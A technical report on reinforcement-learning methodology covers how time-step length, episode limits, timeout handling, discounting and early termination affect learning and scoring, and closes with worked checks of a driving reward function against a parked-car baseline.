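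Tallec and colleagues prove that, for every state and action, Q(s, a) differs from V(s) by an amount of order Δt. In the limit of continuous time, Q equals V and contains no information about which action is better. Baird had made the argument informally in 1994. The proof assumes that the value function is smooth, which isn't true everywhere in practice. In the pendulum swing-up task, for example, the agent can raise the pendulum directly from some states but has to swing it back and forth first from neighbouring ones. The value jumps at the boundary between these states, where even a very short action can matter a great deal.

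### Exploration that averages out

Short steps also weaken exploration. The common ε-greedy method takes a random action with probability ε at each step and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. The random choices are independent of each other, so the effects of a long series of them largely cancel out.

If a cart receives a random push of +1 or −1 at every step, the average push over a second is typically about 0.3 away from zero at 10 steps per second, but only about 0.03 away at 1,000, because the spread of an average falls with the square root of the number of draws. At the faster rate, the cart hardly reaches any new positions. Tallec and colleagues prove that as the step length Δt goes to zero, an agent exploring in this way follows a deterministic path, as if it applied a fixed blend of its usual action and the average random one.

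Exploration noise that persists for a fixed time solves the problem. Tallec and colleagues used an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random disturbance that keeps drifting back towards zero. With their settings, the noise lost most of its previous value in about 0.13 seconds, whatever the step length. For tasks with a few separate actions, they gave each action its own noise process, added the noise to that action's estimated merit and chose the action with the highest total.

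### Learning the difference directly

The remedy for the shrinking gap is to divide it by the step length. Baird's rescaled advantage is

A(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)]/Δt.

In the numerical example above, the wrong action has an advantage of −5 with time steps of 100, 10 and 1 ms. Tallec and colleagues prove that, as the time step shrinks, this advantage approaches a limit that still differs between actions.

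Their algorithm, Deep Advantage Updating, trains one network for V and another for A, and combines them as Q = V + ΔtA. It fixes the advantage of the policy's own action at zero, because otherwise the two networks could shift arbitrary amounts between V and A without changing Q. The learning rate also has to shrink in proportion to Δt. If it shrinks faster, the networks provably stop learning as Δt goes to zero, and if it shrinks more slowly, their parameters can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short physical time.

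The experiments compared this algorithm with DQN on cart-pole, which has discrete actions. They also compared it with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on a pendulum and three simulated walking or running robots. Each test covered a range of step lengths, such as 10 to 0.5 ms for the pendulum and 50 to 2 ms for the four-legged Ant. The graphs showed rescaled returns, averaged over five runs, against physical time.

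Deep Advantage Updating performed reasonably at all step lengths on the pendulum, Ant and BipedalWalker, but its performance on HalfCheetah still varied with step length. As the steps became shorter, DDPG got worse on Ant and HalfCheetah and more erratic on the pendulum. The cart-pole results were too noisy to interpret. Each setting had only five runs, but the difference between the two algorithms on Ant fits the theory.

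DQN and DDPG received the converted discount factor throughout, so short-sightedness can't explain their difficulties. A second version also rescaled their rewards and learning rates, and did slightly worse than the first. Keeping the task the same is therefore not enough to make ordinary Q-learning work with short steps. The study's fixed memory size was a flaw that affected every algorithm. The memory held a million steps of past experience regardless of Δt, which on the pendulum is 10,000 seconds at 10 ms but only 500 seconds at 0.5 ms.

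Since then, Zhu has proposed a way to keep actions apart with one function instead of two, so that errors in a separate estimate of V don't add to errors in the advantage. The new action value divides the gap by 1 − γ, the share of the discounted future that a single step covers, and adds V back:

Q_new(s, a) = V(s) + [Q(s, a) − V(s)]/(1 − γ), in the limit of small Δt.

With a horizon of 10 seconds, the action that loses 5 points per second has a value of 100 − 5 × 10 = 50, compared with 100 for the best action. A learner has to distinguish 50 from 100 instead of 99.995 from 100, and the same action is still best. The algorithm also uses the fact that physical systems change smoothly, by estimating from each recorded step how fast the state was moving.

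Zhu proves that an idealised version of the method, which uses exact averages in place of data, converges at a rate that doesn't deteriorate as Δt shrinks. The proof covers estimates built as weighted sums of fixed features and requires strong enough discounting. In a one-dimensional control problem with known equations of motion, the method found the exact solution from three starting points, including a controller that pushed the wrong way. The method was sensitive to the learning rate. With a rate of 1, the estimates alternated between two values indefinitely. With the strongest discounting in the test, a safety check rejected every update until Zhu reduced the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.1.

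This test confirms the mathematics under favourable conditions, because the chosen features could represent the answer exactly and the algorithm didn't have to infer the motion from data. It doesn't show how well the method performs on robots with neural networks. Zhu notes that convergence guarantees are generally unavailable for such networks.

### Batches and robot cycle times

PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of choosing the action with the highest learned value. Tallec and colleagues excluded such algorithms from their study. Farrahi tested PPO on the robot-arm task, with the agent acting every 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 ms. The physics simulation always ran at 2 ms and every episode lasted 2.4 seconds, so only the frequency of decisions changed. Farrahi ran each setting 30 times, with 10 million physics steps (20,000 simulated seconds) per run, and compared undiscounted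 returns.

With PPO's usual settings, short steps led to worse final performance and long steps to slower learning. PPO updates its policy after collecting a batch of fixed size, here 2,000 decisions. The same settings therefore meant very different training schedules:

| Step | Decisions in a run | Policy updates from full batches | Simulated time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 5 million | 2,500 | 8 s |
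| 16 ms | 1.25 million | 625 | 32 s |
| 64 ms | about 0.3 million | about 160 | 128 s |

With 4 ms time steps, a batch covered little more than three episodes, probably too few for a useful update. With 64 ms steps, each batch covered more than 50 episodes, but the policy was updated only about 160 times in the whole run.

Farrahi then searched for the best batch size at each step length. It was 8,000 decisions at 4 and 8 ms, 4,000 at 16 ms, 2,000 at 32 ms and 1,000 at 64 ms. These batches all lasted 64 seconds, except the one at 4 ms, which lasted 32 seconds and was the largest size in the search. With tuned batches, the average return generally fell as the steps grew longer. An experimenter who had kept the batch at 2,000 decisions might have attributed poor results at short step lengths to the steps themselves, when the cause was largely too little data per update.

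Converting the discount factor γ for steps shorter than 16 ms, along with a similar PPO setting called λ, unexpectedly gave worse results with large batches than leaving both alone. At 4 ms, the unconverted γ of 0.99 has a horizon of only 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds after conversion. Farrahi suspects that a longer horizon in steps brings more samples into each estimate and makes it noisier. Farrahi recommends keeping the batch the same length in seconds, and converting γ and λ only when the steps get longer.

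These rules came from one simulated arm, so Farrahi also tried them on a simulated double pendulum and a real robot arm, and reports that the adjusted settings can beat the usual ones on both when the step length changes. According to the thesis, Mahmood and colleagues found in 2018 that a real arm learned a reaching task better with a medium step length than with the shortest or longest one they tried. On real robots, every trial in the search for a good value takes real time and adds wear to the hardware.

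### Action repeat and sample counts

Action repeat, which holds each action for several frames, lengthens the agent's time step without changing the simulator. *Learning to Locomote* tested it on five simulated robots, using the TD3 algorithm and ten runs per setting. The simulated controllers normally act 60 times per second. Hopper and Walker2D did best without repetition. Ant did best when it held each action for two frames, and Humanoid when it held each for three or four (20 or 15 decisions per second). HalfCheetah was not particularly sensitive to the number of repeats.

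The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't establish that a humanoid should make 15 to 20 decisions per second. TD3 made one learning update per decision, so with a repeat of four it made a quarter as many updates per simulated second. The paper lists a single discount factor of 0.99, and if the training used it throughout, the effective horizon grew from 1.7 to 6.7 seconds. Each random disturbance of an action also lasted four times as long, which helps exploration. We can tell from the results which repeat suited this algorithm and these settings, but not which change was responsible or what step length would be best after retuning.

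Action repeat also makes "a million steps" ambiguous, because steps can be counted in decisions or in frames, and the choice can change which algorithm leads on a graph. Suppose algorithm A acts on every frame and algorithm B on every fourth. If the horizontal axis counts decisions, B has used four times as much simulated time as A at every point, which makes it look quick to learn. If the axis counts frames, both have used the same amount of simulated time, but B has made only a quarter as many updates, assuming each algorithm updates once per decision.

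The best x-axis for a graph of learning progress depends on which resource is scarce. On a real robot that is time, which Tallec and colleagues also used for their graphs. Frames matter more when the simulation is slow to compute, and updates matter more when the neural network accounts for most of the computation. Readers can convert between these measures if a paper states the simulated time, the number of decisions and the number of updates.

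### Short steps or long steps

An agent that acts every 50 ms can imitate one that acts every 100 ms by holding each action for two steps, as long as it can keep track of which step it is on. In a simulator that waits for the agent to compute its action, halving the step therefore can't lower the best possible return, and may raise it by allowing manoeuvres that need fast corrections. A different policy can then become the best one, even if the designer has converted the rewards so that the same movement earns the same return at both step lengths.

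More frequent observations also reveal changes that a slower agent would miss. Zhu gives the example of a patient whose glucose level varies continuously. Doctors want to control it at all times but measure it only occasionally. Many different underlying processes can fit the same widely spaced measurements.

Longer steps make learning easier because the choice of action at each step matters more and random actions last long enough to have an effect. Information about rewards also has to pass back through fewer states. With one-step bootstrapping, a reward ten seconds ahead is 100 states away at 100 ms per step and 1,000 away at 10 ms. Hardware also limits how short steps can be, because cameras deliver a fixed number of frames per second, motors take time to respond, and the policy's network has to finish its calculation before the next action is due.

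The experimenter should start from how quickly the controller has to react and what the hardware allows. If learning fails at that step length, the experimenter should adjust the batch size, exploration and algorithm before lengthening the step, because a longer step may rule out the best policies. Where the step length is free, as in many simulations, the experimenter can tune it like any other setting, as long as every algorithm gets the same opportunity for tuning and the experimenter scores all the finished policies with the same reward per second and per event.

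### Changing Δt while keeping the task the same

The following procedure uses a change from 100 to 50 ms as its example.

1. Keep the physics step of the simulator fixed and change only the number of physics steps per decision. One physics step of 16 ms can produce a different movement from two of 8 ms, which is why Farrahi held it at 2 ms.

2. Multiply running rewards by Δt′/Δt, so that a cost of 0.1 per step becomes 0.05. Leave rewards for events and for distance covered as they are. If the program already computes rewards at every physics step and adds them up over each decision, none of them needs to change.

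3. If the metric is discounted, replace γ with γ^(Δt′/Δt), so that 0.99 becomes 0.995. If it is undiscounted, treat γ as a setting of the learner and try both the old and the converted value.

4. Convert any episode limit counted in steps, so that 300 steps become 600.

5. Record the actions from a few episodes at 100 ms and replay them at 50 ms, holding each for two steps and starting from the same states with the same random events. The undiscounted returns should agree closely. Discounted returns may differ slightly, because the new version also discounts within each old step. If the returns differ by more, compare them term by term. A total that has doubled usually belongs to a running reward that kept its old value per step, or to an event that the program now counts twice.

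6. Express the learner's settings in seconds. A batch of 2,000 decisions becomes 4,000, and the memory of past experience doubles in the same way. Exploration noise should last as long as before. With a fixed entropy weight, halve it if the running rewards per step have halved. Then retune the learning rate and the number of updates per second, since the best values may have changed.

7. Train with several random seeds at both step lengths and plot the results against simulated time, with the number of decisions and updates alongside.

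## Setting episode limits and handling timeouts

An episode limit can be a real deadline in the task, a convenient point to reset the simulation during training, or the period over which an experimenter scores trained policies. Many benchmarks use one number for all three, such as 1,000 steps in the simulated walking tasks, but each needs to be handled differently.

### Deadlines, training resets and scoring windows

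A courier robot that has to reach a lift before the lift leaves has a deadline. Its best action depends on the time left, since a risky shortcut may be worth taking only in the last ten seconds. The robot therefore needs to observe the remaining time. When the deadline passes, the task terminates and the final state has a value of zero.

A simulated walking robot usually has no deadline, but experimenters still stop its episodes after a fixed number of steps so that it starts again from new positions and gathers more varied experience. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue that the learner should bootstrap at such a stop, adding its own estimate of the reward the robot would have received afterwards, rather than treat the stop as the end of the task.

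The scoring window is part of the performance metric. It should match how long the policy has to work in practice, and it can be much longer than the episode limit used in training.

According to Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, the original code for the TD3 algorithm bootstraps at the 1,000-step limit during training, as if the robot could run for ever, but scores the agent on its total reward over 1,000 steps. They note that this works well on the simulated robots but question whether it would work in general. An agent trained this way has no reason to take a risk just before the limit, even when doing so would raise its score.

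### When the scoring window decides the winner

Suppose a steady policy earns 1 point per second for as long as it runs. A fast policy earns 3 points per second but falls after 5 seconds, which ends the episode with a total of 15. The fast policy wins 15 to 10 under a 10-second limit, ties under a 15-second limit, and loses 20 to 15 under a 20-second limit. Neither policy learns or changes its behavior between tests, so the limit alone reverses the ranking.

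Real policies fall at random moments, which moves the tie a little. If the fast policy is equally likely to fall at every moment and lasts 5 seconds on average, its expected total under a limit of L seconds is 15 × (1 − e^(−L/5)). The two policies then tie at a limit of about 14.1 seconds. Readers can work out the ranking under other limits if a paper reports the reward per second and the time to the first fall as well as the return.

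Discounting acts as a soft episode limit. If the original two policies run with no episode limit and a discount factor of γ per second, the steady policy ranks first only when γ is above about 0.92, which corresponds to a horizon of about 12 seconds.

Pardo and colleagues give the episode limit in the Arcade Learning Environment as five minutes of play, but many other Atari papers have allowed thirty. At 60 frames per second and four frames per decision, these caps amount to 4,500 and 27,000 decisions. Suppose agent A scores 400 points a minute but loses its last life after six minutes, while agent B scores 100 points a minute and never runs out of lives. A leads by 2,000 to 500 under the five-minute cap, but B leads by 3,000 to 2,400 under the thirty-minute cap. Scores obtained under different caps therefore should not be ranked together. The same applies to scores expressed as a percentage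 of human performance, unless the human player had the same cap as the agent.

### The update at the end of an episode

With r for the reward just received and V(s′) for the estimated value of the next state, a bootstrapping learner's target for the previous state is

r, if the task has terminated,

r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at a timeout.

Using the termination target at timeouts can distort the values an agent learns. Suppose an agent gets 1 point per step in a task that never ends on its own, with γ = 0.99. Every state is worth 100. But if returns stop at the limit, a state with k steps left appears to be worth 100 × (1 − 0.99^k), which is 63 at the start of a 100-step episode and 1 on the last step. An agent that can't see the time learns the average over the episode, which is about 37 under a 100-step limit and about 90 under a 1,000-step limit.

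These figures are averages of complete returns. With one-step bootstrapping and a limit of T steps, one update in T has a target of 1 and the rest have a target of 1 + 0.99V. The estimate settles where

V = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − 1/T) × V,

which gives about 50 for the 100-step limit and 91 for the 1,000-step limit.

An error that affects every state equally can still change the agent's choices. Suppose the agent can also take a single reward of 60 points that ends the task. It should decline, because continuing is worth 100. A learner that estimates the value of continuing at 37 or 50 will take the reward, while one that estimates it at 90 will decline. The episode limit hasn't changed the best policy for the unlimited task here, but it can keep the agent from learning that policy.

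A survival bonus is a steady stream of this kind, so mishandling timeouts makes the agent underestimate the value of staying upright. *Learning to Locomote*, which varied the survival bonus on Walker2D, separately tested timeout handling by training TD3 on simulated robots with and without bootstrapping at the 1,000-step limit, ten times each. Bootstrapping significantly improved results, most clearly for Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes reach the limit more readily.

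With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the calculation above gives an average error of only about a tenth. Contradictory targets therefore probably did more damage in these experiments than the average error. The same running posture had a target of one step's reward when the episode happened to stop there, and a target close to its full value otherwise.

### Agents that can see the time

When the deadline is real, adding the remaining time to the agent's observations removes the contradiction. Pardo and colleagues call such agents time-aware and illustrate the need for them with a two-state task. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. In state B, it loses 1 point per step and can't leave. With a ten-step limit, an agent that jumps immediately ends with 1 − 9 = −8, while one that waits nine steps before jumping ends with 1. An agent that can't observe the remaining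 time does best by never jumping, which earns 0.

Their driving task has the same structure with chance added. A car sits behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and gets 1 point for arriving in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place 50 per cent of the time. Overtaking succeeds 80 per cent of the time but carries a 10 per cent risk of a collision, which ends the episode. The right choice depends on both the distance to the exit and the time left. Time-aware PPO learned to adapt to both, while ordinary PPO learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position. The mixture differed between training runs and was never optimal.

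The study then compared the two versions of PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps, using ten random seeds. With γ = 0.99, ordinary PPO often did as well as the other version at first and then levelled off, for example on Walker2d and Humanoid. As the robots improved, more of their episodes reached the limit, so the contradictory targets became more common. With γ = 1, the contradictions were larger and ordinary PPO often diverged.

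When episodes were limited to 300 steps on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This helps if the goal is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, but it is useless for a robot that has to keep hopping. Whether seeing the time improves a policy therefore depends on whether the time limit is part of the task.

Agents that don't receive the time as an input often still perform well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that episodes seldom reach it, the discount factor may be small enough that the limit has little effect on the agent's value estimates, or the observations may contain a clue to the time, such as the distance covered.

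### Bootstrapping through training resets

If the time limit is only there to reset the environment during training, the learner's target at a timeout should still include the discounted estimated value of the next state. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. They compared it with other ways of handling timeouts on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move subtracts 1 point, staying in place leaves the score unchanged, and the episode stops after three steps.

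The time-aware agent went to the nearest goal if it had enough time and otherwise stayed put, which is correct if three steps is a real deadline. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the 50-point goal, which is correct if the limit is only a reset. Ordinary Q-learning headed for the nearest goal even when it could not arrive in time, which is wrong for both tasks. It bootstraps on two of every three moves without the time as an input, so cells too far from a goal still gain value from it. By the paper's formula, the 50-point goal gives a cell four steps away a value of about 12, although no agent can reach the goal from there within the three-step limit.

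In the robot experiments, PPO trained on Hopper and Walker2d in episodes of 300 steps, and the tests ran for up to a million steps. PPO with partial-episode bootstrapping clearly beat ordinary PPO. Even with training episodes of only 200 steps, it produced a Hopper policy that kept hopping for a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Its advantage was larger still in a task where a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes in that task were limited to 50 steps, usually enough time for one target, and the tests lasted 1,000 steps.

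Mishandled timeouts can also distort a comparison of other settings. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that a badly sized replay memory, the store of past steps from which a learner draws its updates, can seriously harm learning. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of those experiments, a grid task with a limit of 200 steps, over 30 seeds and confirmed that performance fell quickly as the memory grew. When the learner bootstrapped at timeouts, it learned much faster and the size of the memory made almost no difference. On this task, the harm attributed to large memories came mostly from the handling of the limit.

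Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, identify the same error as one reason soft actor-critic (SAC) had performed worse than PPO on simulated legged robots. Their simulator runs 8,192 robots at once and resets each one automatically, so the "next state" it returns after a timeout is the first state of a new episode. Bootstrapping from that state would estimate a stumbling robot's future return using the value of a newly reset robot. They changed the simulator to return the state before the reset as well.

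SAC also reuses old steps many times, so a bootstrap value calculated when the robot took the step becomes outdated as the policy changes. Sabatini and colleagues store the state before the reset and recalculate its value at every update. SAC matched PPO on the study's four-legged robots and surpassed it on the humanoids when they combined this correction with better-calibrated exploration and five-step targets. They applied the changes together, so the experiments don't show how much the timeout correction contributed.

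Some learners average complete returns and don't bootstrap. For these, *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes recording each episode for longer than the nominal limit. If no reward exceeds r_max, the rewards missing after k extra steps are worth at most

r_max × γ^k / (1 − γ)

to any state before the nominal limit. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, keeping the error below 1 point takes 459 extra steps.

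In potential-based shaping, a final potential of zero is correct when the task terminates or a real deadline passes. If the learner bootstraps through a timeout, the state reached there should keep its usual potential, because the episode has not ended for the learner.

### The "terminated" and "truncated" signals

Until version 0.26, the Gym library, whose interface Gymnasium continues, marked the end of an episode with a single "done" signal and gave the reason only in a separate dictionary of extra information. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one handled timeouts correctly. It rejected replacements for the signal that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have continued to ignore the difference between timeouts and other endings without any error message.

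The step function now returns "terminated" and "truncated" separately. Both can be true at once. According to the Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide*, "truncated" is true whenever the episode reaches its time limit, even if the agent reaches a terminal state on that same step. A program that bootstraps whenever "truncated" is true would therefore credit a robot that falls on the last permitted step with future rewards. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the safe rule as one line of code, equivalent to

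target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′).

A deadline that is part of the task counts as termination under these definitions. Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper sets "truncated" instead, so an experimenter with such a task needs to set "terminated" inside the environment and add the remaining time to the observation.

Libraries differ in how they use the signals. Stable-Baselines3 has handled timeouts in algorithms that learn from stored experience since release 1.1.0 in July 2021, and another release added the same for algorithms such as PPO. CleanRL, a collection of single-file implementations, treated both endings alike in its PPO code when Josh00-Lu proposed a correction in 2024 in *Enhancing Termination and Truncation Handling in CleanRL's PPO Algorithm*. Josh00-Lu told a maintainer that the correction had made a large difference, especially on MuJoCo tasks. But in *PPO Implementation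 Ignores Time Limits*, a discussion of the PureJaxRL library, a commenter replied that proper handling usually changes little.

Neither comment comes with a controlled comparison, and both could be right on different tasks. The error should be small if few episodes reach the limit or if the limit is many times longer than the effective horizon, but large for a robot that rarely falls and trains in short episodes.

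Even a library that handles timeouts correctly can't compensate for an environment that reports them as terminations. In *Migrating from StableBaselines3, not able to reproduce results*, a user describes accidentally setting "terminated" at the step limit of a custom environment. The value estimates collapsed in both Stable-Baselines3 and RLlib.

Code that processes experience in batches must also handle batches that end in the middle of an episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for graphics processors, treats the end of such a batch as an ordinary step and bootstraps from the next state. At a termination or a timeout, it keeps rewards from the next episode out of the calculation. It uses zero as the next value after a termination and the learner's estimate after a timeout.

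### Early termination as a hidden reward

Designers often end an episode when a robot falls or a car crashes, so that the simulator doesn't waste time on a hopeless position. The agent then loses the future rewards it could have expected, worth γV(s′), so ending the episode has the same effect as adding a reward of −γV(s′).

Suppose a car earns 1 point per step, loses 10 points for a collision, and could drive on normally afterwards. With γ = 0.99, ending the episode at the collision also loses it 99 points of discounted future reward, so the total penalty is 109 points, although the reward function specifies only 10. With γ = 0.9, the lost future reward is 9 points and the total penalty is 19. Changing the discount factor therefore changes the relative magnitudes of the reward terms. If the car instead loses 1 point per step, a collision with γ = 0.99 gains it 89 points, because ending the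 episode avoids 99 points of discounted future losses.

*ReBound* (2026), a method for training fast driving without resets, explains that when a collision ends the episode, the learner's target contains only the reward of that step. The learner therefore estimates the return only up to the first collision.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates the effect of termination in an experiment where an expert supervises a pretrained policy and stops it when necessary. Further training is meant to reduce these interventions without degrading the original skill. The experiment set the additional reward to zero everywhere but still counted each intervention as a termination. The policy learned to avoid interventions anyway, and its success rate collapsed. The paper's remedy is to record interventions as truncations, so that the learner still includes the value of the next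 state.

Bootstrapping is less reliable for crashes that always end the episode. The learner never observes what follows a crash, so no data correct its value estimates for crashed states. Pardo and colleagues caution that bootstrapping at an early stop works only if the learner's predictions there are reliable. If a crash really does end the task, it is clearer to treat it as terminal and give it a stated penalty.

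*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the simulation continue after a safety violation but multiplies the weight of all later rewards by e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets the strictness. With λc = 0.1, later rewards keep about 90 per cent of their weight. The reward lost to a violation still depends on how much reward lies ahead, so λ needs the same scrutiny as an explicit penalty.

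### Training with a discount and scoring without one

Discounted training and undiscounted scoring can rank different policies first, even if the program handles every timeout correctly. In a small example from Tessler and Mannor, going left earns 0.5 points on each of two steps, and going right earns 0 and then 2. Without discounting, right is better, with a total of 2 against 1. With a discount factor of γ, the totals are 0.5(1 + γ) for left and 2γ for right, so left ranks first if γ is below 1/3.

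For a task with a fixed episode limit, there is always a discount factor, which depends on the task, above which the best discounted policy also maximizes the undiscounted total. In one grid task, the agent loses 1 point per step, or 0.5 in a puddle in the middle, until it reaches the far wall. The best policy scores −6.5. With a discount factor below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and scores −11.

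Raising γ towards 1 brings the two objectives closer together but makes learning less stable. Tessler and Mannor trained TD3 on Hopper with eight discount factors and five seeds for each, and let the agent see the remaining time. At the end of each run, they took the policy that had seemed best during training and tested it without discounting on 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The last column gives the results of their own method, which replaces the training reward.

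| γ | Effective horizon in steps | Average score, ordinary reward | Average score, replacement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | no discounting | 1,474 | 1,331 |

With the ordinary reward, the same algorithm scores 1,912 with γ = 0.98 and 3,190 with γ = 0.99. If two algorithms were run with these different values, a reader could easily mistake the effect of the discount factor for a difference in quality. Tessler and Mannor attribute the low scores at small γ to short-sightedness and the low score at γ = 1 to unstable learning. The gains from the replacement reward support the first explanation, since they are large at γ = 0.97 and 0.98 and absent at γ = 1. The results are considerably uncertain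 because each is based on five seeds, and at γ = 0.98 the standard deviation between seeds was more than 600 points for both methods.

In principle, dividing the reward at step t by γ^t cancels the discount exactly. But with γ = 0.9, this multiplies a reward after 100 steps by about 38,000, which is too large for a neural network to handle. The practical method is to train a second network on pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour, adjusting the new reward until the stretch with the higher undiscounted total also has the higher discounted total. This takes much more computation but no additional steps in the simulator.

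### Choosing a limit

1. Decide whether the task has a deadline. If it does, signal termination when the time runs out and let the agent observe the remaining time. If it doesn't, signal truncation and bootstrap.

2. Set the scoring window in seconds, from the time for which the policy has to work in use. Score the same policies again with half and double the window. If the ranking changes, find the tie, as for the steady and fast policies, and report it.

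3. Make training episodes long enough for the agent to complete the task at least once, as the 50-step limit did in the cube task. Shorter episodes give more varied starts but may never reach some states. Starting from a wider range of positions helps with this.

4. Test the learner on an environment that pays 1 point per step, never terminates and stops after 100 steps. With γ = 0.99 and no entropy bonus, the estimated value should approach 100. If it settles between about 37 and 50, the program is counting timeouts as terminations.

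5. Try several discount factors for each algorithm, and score all the resulting policies with the same undiscounted metric and window.

6. Record why each episode ended, and plot the share of timeouts next to the learning curve.

Several patterns in the results suggest that the limit is distorting them:

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning levels off as more episodes reach the limit | The program counts timeouts as terminations | Run the constant-reward test in step 4 |
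| The robot lunges or gives up in the last second | The agent has learned a deadline | Run the policy for twice as long |
| A larger replay memory makes learning much worse | Stored timeouts give contradictory targets | Bootstrap at timeouts and repeat |
| Collisions become rarer, but so do successes | The hidden cost of termination outweighs the task reward | Compare γV(s′) with the stated penalty |
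| Many failed episodes have exactly the same score | The limit sets the score of inaction, such as a parked car that pays a cost per step | Change the limit and score the policy again |

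## Checking a driving reward by hand

A parked car never hits anything and receives a fixed penalty at each step until the episode limit. Its return is that penalty times the number of steps, so it is a convenient standard for judging riskier policies. Knox and colleagues propose two checks that compare driving with staying parked. Both need only the task specification and a few assumptions about a typical drive.

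### Ranking three trips

The simpler check compares the returns of three trips. In the first, the car stays parked until time runs out; in the second, it drives well but crashes halfway to its destination; and in the third, it arrives safely. Knox and colleagues calculate each return by adding up the rewards without discounting. Nearly everyone would rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last, so a reward function that produces any other order has a flaw.

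Isele and colleagues published a reward function in 2018 for a car that has to cross an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points on every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. The episode limit is 20 seconds when nothing blocks the car's view. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, or six lane widths. The returns are:

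- parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1
- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- success: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8

This reward function ranks the trips correctly.

The comparison includes the successful trip because a car can maximize some rewards without moving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier reward function that contained only penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Under that reward, a parked car gets 0, the highest possible return, as long as other drivers steer around it. The car in that earlier work learned to drive only because it also imitated human drivers and the simulator replayed recorded traffic that ran into stationary cars.

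### The indifference point

A reward function can rank the three trips correctly and still make a crash far too cheap. To find out, Knox and colleagues compare the parked car with a gamble, a policy that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which the two have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

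Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)].

For the intersection, p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835. Driving ranks above parking if the car gets across on more than 83.5 per cent of its attempts.

Converting the probability to a distance makes it easier to compare with human driving. At the indifference point, a car that crashes on about every sixth attempt scores the same as one that never sets off. It completes p/(1 − p) = 5.06 crossings for each crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds half a crossing. The car therefore covers 5.56 crossings, or 0.11 km, per collision.

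The result doesn't depend much on the assumed driving time. If a crossing took 6 seconds instead of 4, the distance would be 0.12 km.

The same method works for any task that offers a safe default and a risky alternative. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game in which the player can finish a level with one action or first look for more points and risk running out of time. The indifference point is the chance of success at which looking for more points becomes worthwhile.

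### Changing one setting at a time

Suppose a trained policy crosses the intersection on 80 per cent of its attempts, for a return of 0.8 each time, and crashes halfway on the rest, for a return of −10.1. Its expected return is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−10.1) = −1.38. A policy that parks scores −1, so it ranks above the trained policy.

The table shows the effect of changing one setting. The returns of the three trips in the base case, and the indifference point that follows from them, come from Knox and colleagues. The other figures were calculated for this report, with the successful drive kept at 4 seconds.

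| Setting | Success | Crash | Parked | 80% policy | Ranks first | Indifference point | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 | −1.38 | Parking | 83.5% | 0.11 km |
| Limit of 60 s | 0.8 | −10.1 | −3 | −1.38 | Driving | 65.1% | 0.05 km |
| Steps of 0.05 s, same cost per step | 0.2 | −10.4 | −4 | −1.92 | Driving | 60.4% | 0.04 km |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 0.8 | −5.1 | −1 | −0.38 | Driving | 69.5% | 0.06 km |
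| All rewards times ten | 8 | −101 | −10 | −13.8 | Parking | 83.5% | 0.11 km |

The policy drives the same way in every row. Isele and colleagues used the 60-second limit for intersections where something blocks the view. Tripling the limit leaves the driver's return unchanged but triples the penalty for staying parked. Shortening the steps changes the ranking only because the penalty per step stays at 0.01 instead of falling to 0.0025. Halving the collision penalty improves only the driver's return, and scaling every reward by the same factor of ten doesn't change the ranking.

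The parked car's return therefore depends on the episode limit as much as on any harm from staying put. Unless the task has a real deadline, the experimenter should calculate this return over a realistic waiting time instead.

A shortcut gives the approximate distance without solving for p:

route lengths per collision ≈ collision penalty / [G(success) − G(parked)].

In the base case the shortcut gives 10/1.8 = 5.56. This matches the full calculation because the car's return just before the crash, −0.1, is midway between the returns for parking and success. With the 60-second limit, the shortcut gives 2.6 and the full calculation 2.4. By the shortcut, each extra kilometre per collision adds 90 points to the required penalty under the base settings, so a standard of 1,000 km per collision needs a penalty of 90,000.

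Repeating the check with the learner's discount factor can show that training and scoring favour different policies. Isele and colleagues used γ = 0.99. If the learner discounts on every 0.2-second step and the limit is 60 seconds, the 80 per cent policy has a discounted return of −1.33 and the parked car −0.95. Training then favours parking, although driving has the higher undiscounted score, because discounting reduces the cost of a long wait much more than the penalty for a collision two seconds away.

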